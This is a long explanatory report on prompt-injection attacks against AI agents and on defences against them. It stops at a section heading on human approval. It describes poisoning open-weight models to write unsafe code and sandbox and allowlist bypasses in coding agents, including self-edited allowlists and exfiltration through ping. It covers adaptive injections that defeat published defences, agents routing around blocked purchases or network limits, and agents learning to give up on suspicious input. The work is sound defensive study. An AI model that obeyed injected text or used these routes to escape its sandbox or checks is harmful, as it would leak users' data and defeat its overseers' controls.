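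An attacker can also tamper with the model. Anybody can download and modify an open-weight model. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University and the company Semgrep, gave one extra training to make it write unsafe code. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten training examples were enough to make it reliably produce code open to remote code execution. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to corrupt. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, did something similar to five open-weight models with different designs, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one badly made model.

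The attacker would still have to persuade people to use the altered copy. Attackers who poison software packages have to do the same, and they have often succeeded. An expert who suspects a package can take it apart and find the harmful code, but a model consists of billions of numbers, which nobody can yet read reliably enough to rule out a hidden behavior.

### Coding agents

Software developers let agents run commands on their computers, where a mistake can expose passwords or damage a project. Two common safeguards limit the danger without requiring developers to approve every step. An allowlist contains seemingly harmless commands that the agent may run without asking. A sandbox restricts programs to certain files and network connections.

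In the coding tool Cursor, the allowlist failed because what many commands do depends on settings outside the command itself. CVE-2026-22708 let an attacker change those settings so that an approved command such as `git branch`, which normally lists the versions of a project, ran the attacker's code. Cursor had approved the commands in advance, so it didn't ask the developer before running them. Help Net Security concludes that the allowlist made the attack easier.

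A simpler attack used `ping`, a command that Anthropic had let its coding agent, Claude Code, run without approval. `ping` tests whether another computer responds, but first it looks up that computer's name on the network. Researchers showed that text in a code file could lead the agent to put a secret key into that name, and the lookup would then send the key to the attacker's server.

Another flaw in the sandbox of OpenAI's Codex, CVE-2025-59532, let the agent's own output change the sandbox's boundaries. An attacker who could steer the model could therefore loosen the restrictions on it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar weakness in Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. Amp could edit the settings file that contained its own allowlist, so an injected instruction could make it add a dangerous command to the list and then run it. Operating system designers settled long ago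 that a restricted program must not be able to change its own restrictions.

OWASP tracks 53 projects that involve agents, and 28 of them are coding agents. Claude Code has had 22 security advisories (public notices of flaws), more than any other coding agent, while n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, has had 57. These counts are a poor guide to which product is safest, because popular products attract more researchers and careful companies publish more notices. Frequent releases are a clearer problem. Seven of the projects release a new version at least daily, so a company that needs a week to check an update can't keep up.

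### Agents that rely on other agents

Suppose the manager's assistant summarises a stranger's email and passes the summary to an agent that prepares invoices. The invoicing agent receives a message from a colleague's assistant, with no sign that a stranger wrote the important part. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, notes that agents also communicate with each other in ordinary language. So at each handover, the next agent may treat the attacker's text as an instruction, and the text now seems to come from a more trustworthy source.

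Zenity's researchers showed how to use one agent to get around a limit on another. They had ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, add a tablet to the basket of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase, so the researchers had it ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that Rufus needed no trick or hidden instruction. It had received what looked like a normal request from a customer, and OpenAI's safeguards didn't apply to Rufus.

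In another of their tests, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. The sign-up page contained hidden instructions, and Atlas sent a message to all the user's WhatsApp contacts inviting them to sign up too. This resembles an internet worm, but it spreads less easily because each new victim has to give the link to an agent in a browser where WhatsApp is open. However, a message in plain language could in principle work on agents from several companies, while older worms needed a particular bug in a particular program. OpenAI said that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year, and it has since announced that it is retiring the browser.

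Users may not know how many AI systems handle their requests. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed the 487 connectors in Claude's directory and found that 189 appear to pass requests to a second AI service. The second service could misread hostile text even if Claude did not. False information can also spread without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes agents that respond to a failing system by inventing an answer, which other agents then accept as true.

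### Which of these failures are new?

Christodorescu and colleagues collected eleven attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT, Devin and Cursor, and compared each with the established rules of computer security. All eleven began with text that an attacker had put somewhere such as a web page, an uploaded file or a bug report, and all eleven broke the rule that information should flow only where it is allowed to go. In six, the agent had more access than it needed.

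The attacks took varied and often mundane routes. Devin, a coding agent, started a web server that put its files on the public internet. OpenAI's Operator copied personal details from a site where the user was signed in and pasted them into a box on the attacker's page. Another attack reused a trick that criminals play on people, in which a web page told the agent to click a button that secretly copied a command, then paste the command into the computer's terminal. The researchers compare several of the cases to buffer overflows, a decades-old flaw in which oversized input spills into other parts of a program's memory and the computer runs it as code. In nearly every case, an ordinary restriction would have blocked that particular route, even with the model fully deceived.

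The July 2026 research on the forged click, the poisoned memories, the altered open-weight model and the changing connectors has less in common than Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security*. Constantin groups the four together as exposing a single flaw, that people give models accounts, memory and the power to act. The forged click involves no text from the attacker, unlike all eleven of the older cases. Paxton-Fear's model is dangerous before anyone connects it to an account, because a developer may copy its code by hand. The connector study found no attack, only out-of-date approvals. The memory research is closest to the older cases, since planted text had already persisted in the ChatGPT app. Zhang and colleagues added an automatic way to write the emails and a test of whether the agent later acted on them.

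If a model never obeyed an outsider's instructions, none of the eleven attacks would work on it as described. The forged click would still work, and attackers could still steal an agent's keys or exploit the flaw in the MCP software. These are old kinds of security failure that now occur in agents, and engineers know how to repair them. The faults in Cursor and Codex are partly of this kind because the limits that failed were ordinary code, although an attacker would normally need to mislead the model to exploit them.

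Even that model would have some problems that depend on how language models work. It could still save a false address, which is information and not an instruction. It could also have a habit that someone trained into it. Like Rufus, it could carry out a reasonable-looking request from another company's agent without detecting that the agent was not allowed to make the purchase itself.

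## How well do trained models and filters resist these attacks?

Developers try to stop a model from obeying outsiders by training it to ignore instructions in outside text, by marking that text so that the model can recognise it, and by screening text with a filter. Each method relies on a trained model to judge text correctly, so each fails some of the time. Published failure rates range from a few hundredths of a percent to 100 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in the attackers and tests used.

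### How the defences work

Models learn to rank instructions by source through practice tasks. Suppose the task is to summarise the sales manager's unread mail, and one practice email contains an instruction, planted by the developer, to forward the price list. In supervised training, the developer records what the model does without the planted instruction, then trains it to do the same when the instruction is there. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task and earns a reward of 1 if it finishes the summary and ignores the planted instruction, and 0 otherwise.

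*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) points out a drawback of that reward. An agent that ignores the order but stops halfway through the summary gets the same 0 as one that sends out the price list. The model can therefore learn to give up whenever an email looks suspicious.

Training a model to resist planted orders takes thousands of examples, and developers now use other models to write them. According to *PISmith* (2026), a paper about a similar tool, OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted it and finished their own task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new kinds of attack. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

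Marking outside text takes less work than changing the model. Spotlighting puts markers around the email and tells the model what they mean. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the manager's request after the email, so the attacker's text isn't the last thing in the context.

A filter is usually a much smaller model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each email, and the software blocks the email if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also more genuine mail. If the manager gets 100 emails a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of them, she loses about one real message a day.

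Some detectors test how a text affects a model instead of examining its wording. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the email that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the email has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the manager's request in the second run with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries to send the price list to the same address in both runs, the instruction must have come from the email, because the second run did not include the manager's request.

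### How researchers measure resistance

Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tools. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as transferring money to the attacker's account. Software then checks whether the agent accomplished each one. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

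The attacker's goal in a test affects how secure a model appears. StruQ, which introduces a training method, tested whether an attacker could make a model print a set phrase. That is easy to check, but it takes only one output, whereas stealing a file may take several correct tool calls in a row. A weak model can look secure against file theft because it can't complete those steps.

Attacks may come from a fixed list or from someone who adapts them. People often use "adaptive" for two different advantages, which He et al. separate. The attacker may know how the defence works, and may also see the result of each attempt and rewrite the text. A defence can hold up against one advantage and fail against the other.

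A test also has to record whether the agent still does its job, since an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero. He and colleagues tested the PromptGuard filter with a small model, Qwen3-4B, against injections that imitate chat formatting. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 46 percent to 0.24 percent. But the share of users' tasks the agent finished also fell, from 32 percent to 16 percent, because the filter discarded the whole tool result along with the attack. An attacker who wanted only to stop the sales manager's assistant from working could therefore still succeed.

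### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k attempts fail. With a 1 percent success rate, an attacker has about a 10 percent chance of getting in after 10 attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300. If a better model reduces the rate to 0.1 percent, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same 63 percent chance, but sending ten times as many emails may cost almost nothing.

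Real attempts are rarely independent, partly because some tasks are harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works on one task in five and never works on the others. The success rate is 20 percent after one attempt and still 20 percent after 200. Any variation in difficulty between tasks makes the average success rate after repeated attempts lower than the value the formula gives. Sending the same text again also adds little if the model tends to respond in the same way.

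In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance that at least one attempt would succeed reached 78.6 percent after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 79 percent after eight. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards.

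Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p rises as they learn. If they practise on their own account first, the victim may see only the last of hundreds of attempts. But a vendor that notices the failed attempts can lower p by blocking the account or retraining the model.

For an attacker who writes to many people once each, the useful figure is the expected number of successes, which is the number of attempts times the success rate (k × p), even if the attempts aren't independent. At a 1 percent rate, one email to each of 10,000 assistants would yield 100 successes on average. Because copies of a model share their weaknesses, though, the attack might succeed against a large number of them at once or against none.

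### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. Most had been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models that need such defences.

In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed several injections, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best injections to write the next batch. In one version, a language model suggested changes to the most successful texts. In another, reinforcement learning trained the attacking model on the scores. For each defence, the researchers picked the method that seemed most likely to work. They allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether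 a working attack existed, not how many attempts it would take to find one.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Under the adaptive search, the rate rose above 95 percent for both. One successful injection disguised the attacker's task as a step that company policy required before the agent could do what the user had asked. Repeating the user's request does little to stop this, because the agent treats the extra step as part of carrying out that request.

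Trained models did no better. Fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model that its developers trained to resist injections, but adapted attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time. The attacks on StruQ worked in every case, often by imitating the style of the developer's instructions. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks has repeatedly failed and only training against attacks that keep improving has produced real resistance. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red uses attacks that keep improving, so the 2025 results may not apply to its newer models.

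Three of the four filters, including Google's Model Armor, missed more than 90 percent of the adaptive attacks. PIGuard, the best of the four, missed 71 percent. Many of the injections looked like routine office instructions. One told the agent that a new policy required it to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to flag that sentence would also flag a lot of genuine mail. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

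MELON is the clearest example of how much it helps an attacker to know the defence. The search for attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent of the time with it. Once the defence was known, the search soon found a conditional injection, which instructed any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instructions above. MELON's second run, which only summarises, therefore ignored the attack, while the first run carried it out.

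The researchers also held an online red-teaming competition, in which more than 500 people attacked the systems to find their weaknesses. Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks never worked and the automated search worked in 69 percent. The participants together broke every scenario, despite having limited information about the defences. A scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded, so this doesn't mean that a typical participant could do it. The combined result is still relevant because a product on the internet also faces many attackers.

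These results are from October 2025, and the models behind the defences, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. Most of the defences were also academic prototypes, tested one at a time. The lesson about method has lasted better. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can adapt.

### Does training on more attacks help?

In November 2026, Help Net Security reported a finding by He and colleagues that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack than agents retrained on a smaller one. The study did not compare retrained agents with agents that had no such training, so it does not show whether the training itself makes agents easier to hijack.

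Researchers ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three kinds of attack that were new to both. One kind used fixed text, and the other two could rewrite their text over about 250 attempts per task. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5 percent of the tasks and the other copy in 27.5 percent.

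That is 19 tasks against 11. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with supervised training. The larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but apart from the first, the differences were only one or two tasks each. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks from cases where simple attacks had already worked on Qwen3-4B, as Help Net Security notes, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary task would fail.

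The explanation from He and colleagues is more convincing than the headline result. When an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it gets rewarded for using that trick again. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a tool can pass them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. The model then trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks.

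To test this, the researchers built a tool that sorts successful injections by technique and earns an extra reward for using a new one. Its collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections. Training on the tool's injections produced the most resistant models in all four comparisons. With reinforcement learning, the worst case for Qwen3-4B fell to 20 percent. So a large collection does no harm in itself, but a vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks means little without a measure of how much those attacks differ.

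The full PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves something the user asked for. With the full system, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text had the most success against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model already trained to rank instructions by source, where they succeeded at 10 percent of the 40 weak spots. Before PIPETTE, the same attackers had hijacked that model in 92.5 percent of the tasks.

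The hardened agents stayed useful. Qwen3-4B completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 percent before training. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks had cut Llama-8B's completion rate from 40 percent to 15 percent.

PIPETTE has been tested less severely than the twelve defences of 2025. Its attackers used a small model to write their injections, had no instructions about how PIPETTE works and included no people. Results for Meta-SecAlign show how much such conditions can matter. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on it succeeded 96 percent of the time on AgentDojo, while He and colleagues' attacks on their version, based on Llama-8B, succeeded at most 12.5 percent of the time. The same attackers succeeded only 17.5 percent of the time against Llama-8B without any defence, so most of the apparent safety came from a weaker attacker, a different set of tasks or a model that struggles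 to complete tasks.

### What developers report about their newest models

Developers publish a system card, a document of test results, with most major models. The oldest figure below comes from বং-সময় সংবাদ's *ক্লড ওপাস 4 এবং ক্লড সনেট 4*, a Bengali-language article about Anthropic's card of May 2025. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, summarises Anthropic's card of June 2026. The figures for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's (2026) *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

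iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes an outside test that included Google's Gemini 4 models. The tester, Gray Swan (2026), is a security company that runs a permanent public competition with more than 23,000 participants and builds its tests partly from the attacks they find. It also works privately for AI developers, but says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it reports about them.

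| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 600 scenarios, including coding, browsing and email | About 10%, per attack | বং-সময় সংবাদ |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09%, with 200 attempts per scenario | Digital Applied |
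| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77%, per attempt | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.87%, from a robustness score of 97.13% | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | Gray Swan's injection test | 2.3% within 15 attacks | iAfrica |
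| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, December 2026 | Gray Swan's injection test | 94.3% within 15 attacks | iAfrica |

The tests behind the table changed over time, so it isn't safe to conclude that Claude got worse between May 2025 and February 2026, or that it then improved more than fortyfold in four months. Comparisons within one test are better evidence, and most of them show attacks succeeding less often. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the attack success rate in coding fell to a fifth. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, the rate fell by about a quarter, if OpenAI kept the same tests. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an outside test of indirect injection. By December, two Gemini 4 models had narrowly overtaken Anthropic's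 on Gray Swan's tracker.

Newer models don't always resist attacks better. In the 2025 card, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted injections better than Opus 4 when neither had safeguards. The improvement also hasn't reached everyone. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones on Gray Swan's tests. A company that runs Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron without adding safeguards has roughly the protection that defences offered in 2025.

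Small differences in how developers count can also change what a success rate means. A rate of 0.41 percent would be excellent if 200 attempts broke only that share of the scenarios. But if 0.41 percent of single attempts worked, and the attempts were independent, 200 of them would break 56 percent of the scenarios. Similarly, if the 15 attacks on Gemini 4 Argon were independent, its 2.3 percent rate corresponds to about 0.16 percent per attack, which would grow to 14 percent over 100 attacks and 79 percent over 1,000. The true figures would be lower if some scenarios were harder to break than others, and higher if the attacker learned from earlier attempts.

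GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05 percent of direct injections. This is OpenAI's most impressive figure but also the hardest to interpret, because GPT-Red wrote those attacks and OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train the model. The result shows that the training worked against that attacker. It is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a person with a different approach, especially since other attack tools easily fall into repeating a few tricks. Indirect injections succeeded far more often.

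Some developers change the test from one model card to the next. Anthropic measured the improvement in Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark, so outsiders can't directly compare those results with older ones. Developers have good reasons to replace old tests, which become too easy and whose attacks models may have trained on, but the changes leave no continuous record from 2025.

Outside testers also disagree. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measures attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker recorded a 2.5 percent attack success rate for the same model, though PromptArmor may have written its claim before the tracker came out in December. Either way, a model with no failures on one company's test can still fail another's.

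### Is a low rate low enough?

One reading of these figures is that the problem is becoming manageable. The best models now resist attacks that would have fooled their predecessors, while still finishing their tasks. A successful injection also does harm only if the agent has access or tools worth exploiting and the user doesn't stop the action. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in a test, not the chance of a real breach. If most criminals send crude, copied attacks, their success rate may be far below the one in the system cards, where testers use the strongest attacks they have.

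These rates can also be read as still too high for a security barrier. The Bengali article on the 2025 card calls 99 percent a failing grade in application security. Parameterised queries, by comparison, stop SQL injection however often the attacker tries. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87 percent, a thousand attempts as good as OpenAI's would succeed about 29 times. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, also warns that attackers are getting better, using long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

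The two readings mostly apply to different attackers. The newest models are hard to fool with a clumsy email sent to everybody, and further training should make them harder to fool. But an attacker who wants a particular company's price list can buy access to the same model, spend a week on the wording and send only their best attempt, so the average success rate hardly matters to them.

Knowing how the success rate grows with the number of attempts would settle more of the argument. If it levels off early, the remaining failures are concentrated in a few kinds of task, which a developer can find and fix. If it keeps climbing, a persistent attacker will eventually succeed on almost any task. The success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8 to 78.6 percent over 200 attempts, which is much slower than the formula predicts but nowhere near levelling off at a safe rate. Newer models start with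 much lower rates, but a test that stops at 15 attacks can't show how high those rates would eventually rise.

Until developers publish results for hundreds or thousands of attempts, the cautious reading is better for an agent like the sales manager's assistant. The company shouldn't rely on the model alone to keep strangers from getting the price list.

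## What protection can be built around the model, and what does it cost?

A company can assume that an email will sometimes fool the model, and limit what the model can do when that happens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. The model may request any action, but separate software checks each request against a written policy before carrying it out.

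The same check also covers accidents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do at its user's request, it can also do because of an injection or a mistake. The hard part is writing rules that stop the theft but still let the assistant answer Hartmann.

### How CaMeL works

One of the leading designs is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" idea, in which the model that can act never reads untrusted text and the model that reads it can't act. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how the parts fit together:

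1. A planning model receives the manager's request but no emails or files. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, with every tool call the task needs.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs this program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable, which the planner never sees.
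4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy and blocks the call if it breaks a rule.

Suppose the manager asks for a summary of her unread mail, and one message contains the attacker's text. The planner sees only her request and might write:

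```
mail = search_mail("unread")
summary = reader("Summarise these messages", mail)
show(summary)
```

The attacker's wording may take over the reading model completely, but that model can only return text, which the interpreter stores as `summary`. To steal the price list, the attacker also needs the assistant to search for it and call the sending tool. The program contains neither step and the email can't add them, so the assistant never fetches the price list. The attacker can still falsify the summary, for example by leaving out a competitor's offer.

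Other requests need a program that sends mail. To give Hartmann the delivery date, the planner might write:

```
mail = latest_mail("Hartmann")
contract = find_file("Hartmann contract")
date = reader("Find the delivery date", contract)
reply = reader("Write a reply with this date", mail, date)
send(mail.sender, reply)
```

If the latest message comes from an attacker who has copied Hartmann's name, this program would address the reply to the attacker. But the reply includes a date from the contract, so it carries a tag that limits it to people who may read the contract. The attacker's address isn't among theirs, so the interpreter blocks the call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a policy that keeps private data from unauthorised recipients.

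The tags record where information came from, but a false statement can come from an acceptable source. If the attacker writes from Hartmann's real account, hidden text could lead the reading model to put the wrong date in the reply. The interpreter would send that reply because it breaks no rule.

### What CaMeL costs and misses

CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). Seven percentage points would be a small loss in exchange for stopping most injections. In later tests, researchers measured a much larger loss, although they were presenting systems of their own.

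Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With the policy checks on, every attack failed, but CaMeL completed only 18 of the 48 runs, about half as many as with the checks off. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59.

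Part of the loss comes from the planner, which has to write a complete, correct program before it has seen any of the data. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 usually wrote the part that fetched the information and stopped before the part the user wanted. Better models should make fewer such mistakes. Planning is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to allow for whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo.

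A better planner won't recover all the lost tasks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The account number has to come from the file, but the file is untrusted, and a strict policy forbids using untrusted text to choose where money goes. Garby and colleagues let their agent override the policy in such cases through an explicit step called endorsement. Their agent was as useful as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. CaMeL's developers saw the same kind of failure and said their design isn't meant to prevent it.

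Garby and colleagues also examined how much protection came from the plan and how much from the policy checks. Of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, 97 required a tool or file that no sensible plan for the task would include. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text was generally enough to stop those attacks, but the other 47 could succeed within a normal plan. Isolating the planner also failed when the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner then wrote a program that would carry out whichever tool call the file named, so without policy checks, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the call.

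The tags can miss information too. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a step that depends on a secret changes the variable. If the secret causes the program to skip that step, the variable stays unmarked, but its unchanged value still reveals something about the secret. An outsider would struggle to exploit this, because the planner that writes the program hasn't normally read the outsider's text. To rule out this kind of error, Garby and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof that their own system's rules are correct, but CaMeL has no such proof.

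The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without extra policies, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the applicants. The coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into a sentence telling a notification agent to message Julie. The notification agent's planner treated the whole sentence as its user's request and added an email to an outside address.

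The repair sends the instruction and the data separately, much as a parameterised query does in SQL. On a wider set of tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no protection, 0.2 percent of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the repair. It would work between agents from different companies only if they all adopted the same arrangement.

Implementation details also matter. *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear reduction in attacks from a control modelled on CaMeL, though it limits that conclusion to its own adaptation.

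### Simpler designs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends six designs, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What remains a problem |
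|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't see the results of the actions it picks from a fixed list | The assistant couldn't summarise mail |
| Plan then execute | Text that the agent reads can't add steps to its plan | An email can change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document can't use tools, and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A fake invoice can pass as a real one |
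| Dual LLM | The model with tools can't see untrusted text, and the model that sees it has no tools | A drafted reply can contain the attacker's wording |
| Code then execute (CaMeL's pattern) | Text that the agent reads can't change the program for the task | The program can process false information |
| Context minimisation | The user's request can't affect the final answer, because software removes it first | The request can still affect an earlier step, such as a database search |

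How much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because strangers' messages should seldom decide which steps it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer decide to run another query after seeing a result. A fixed plan also doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the tools in it. If the plan is to find and move files, an injection could still make the agent move confidential ones to a public drive.

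These researchers doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models. They would rather companies build agents that do fewer things.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work unsupervised. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but it also covers damage other than data theft, such as deleted appointments.

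The sales manager's assistant has all three properties. The company could let it read messages only from approved senders, but then it would miss enquiries from new customers, and an approved sender might forward a stranger's text. Without access to private data, it couldn't find Hartmann's contract. The most practical choice is to let it write freely to known recipients and ask the manager before writing to anyone else. An agent's permissions may also change during a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connections before it opens internal files. Meta warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

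David C favours a stricter rule, under which an agent's access drops to that of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The Record reports that he mentioned a social media proposal, apparently this rule, whose author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Microsoft describes a less strict version that restricts where information can go. In its example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, which their colleague Marco isn't yet allowed to see. After reading Priya's and Marco's emails, the agent can't write to Marco without asking Alex, because its reply might contain the figures. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could reply without asking.

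### Keys, sandboxes and ways to undo mistakes

Some limits work with almost any agent. A company can give the assistant a key that opens only one mail thread and one folder and expires after an hour. This limits what a thief could do with the key, but it doesn't stop an attacker from misdirecting the assistant within that hour. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid key may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent has authority to take there.

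Narrow permissions can also combine to give an agent broad access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that can't open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it. A review that considers each permission separately would miss this.

Sandboxes reduce how often an agent has to ask for approval, because commands that can't reach anything important don't need it. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation.

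Limits on outgoing connections have to cover indirect routes. Suppose a sandbox blocks the internet but lets agents reach an internal service that downloads software packages. If that service will fetch any address, the agents can reach the internet through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes agents that did this during a developer's internal tests. The agents also used the service's shared storage to communicate between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. EchoLeak similarly got data out through a Microsoft service that the rules allowed.

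Making actions reversible is often less burdensome than preventing them. Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a check because developers keep earlier versions and can compare them. The sales manager's assistant could save drafts, move mail to a recoverable folder instead of deleting it, and hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can undo the action. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a price list, so sending one deserves a stricter check than moving it between folders.

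Logs can shorten the search for an attack's cause, though they don't stop the attack. Microsoft's FIDES, a system that tags data much as CaMeL does, records the tags and the policy decision for every tool call. An investigator could see that untrusted text was in the assistant's context when it tried to send the price list.

### Does human approval work?

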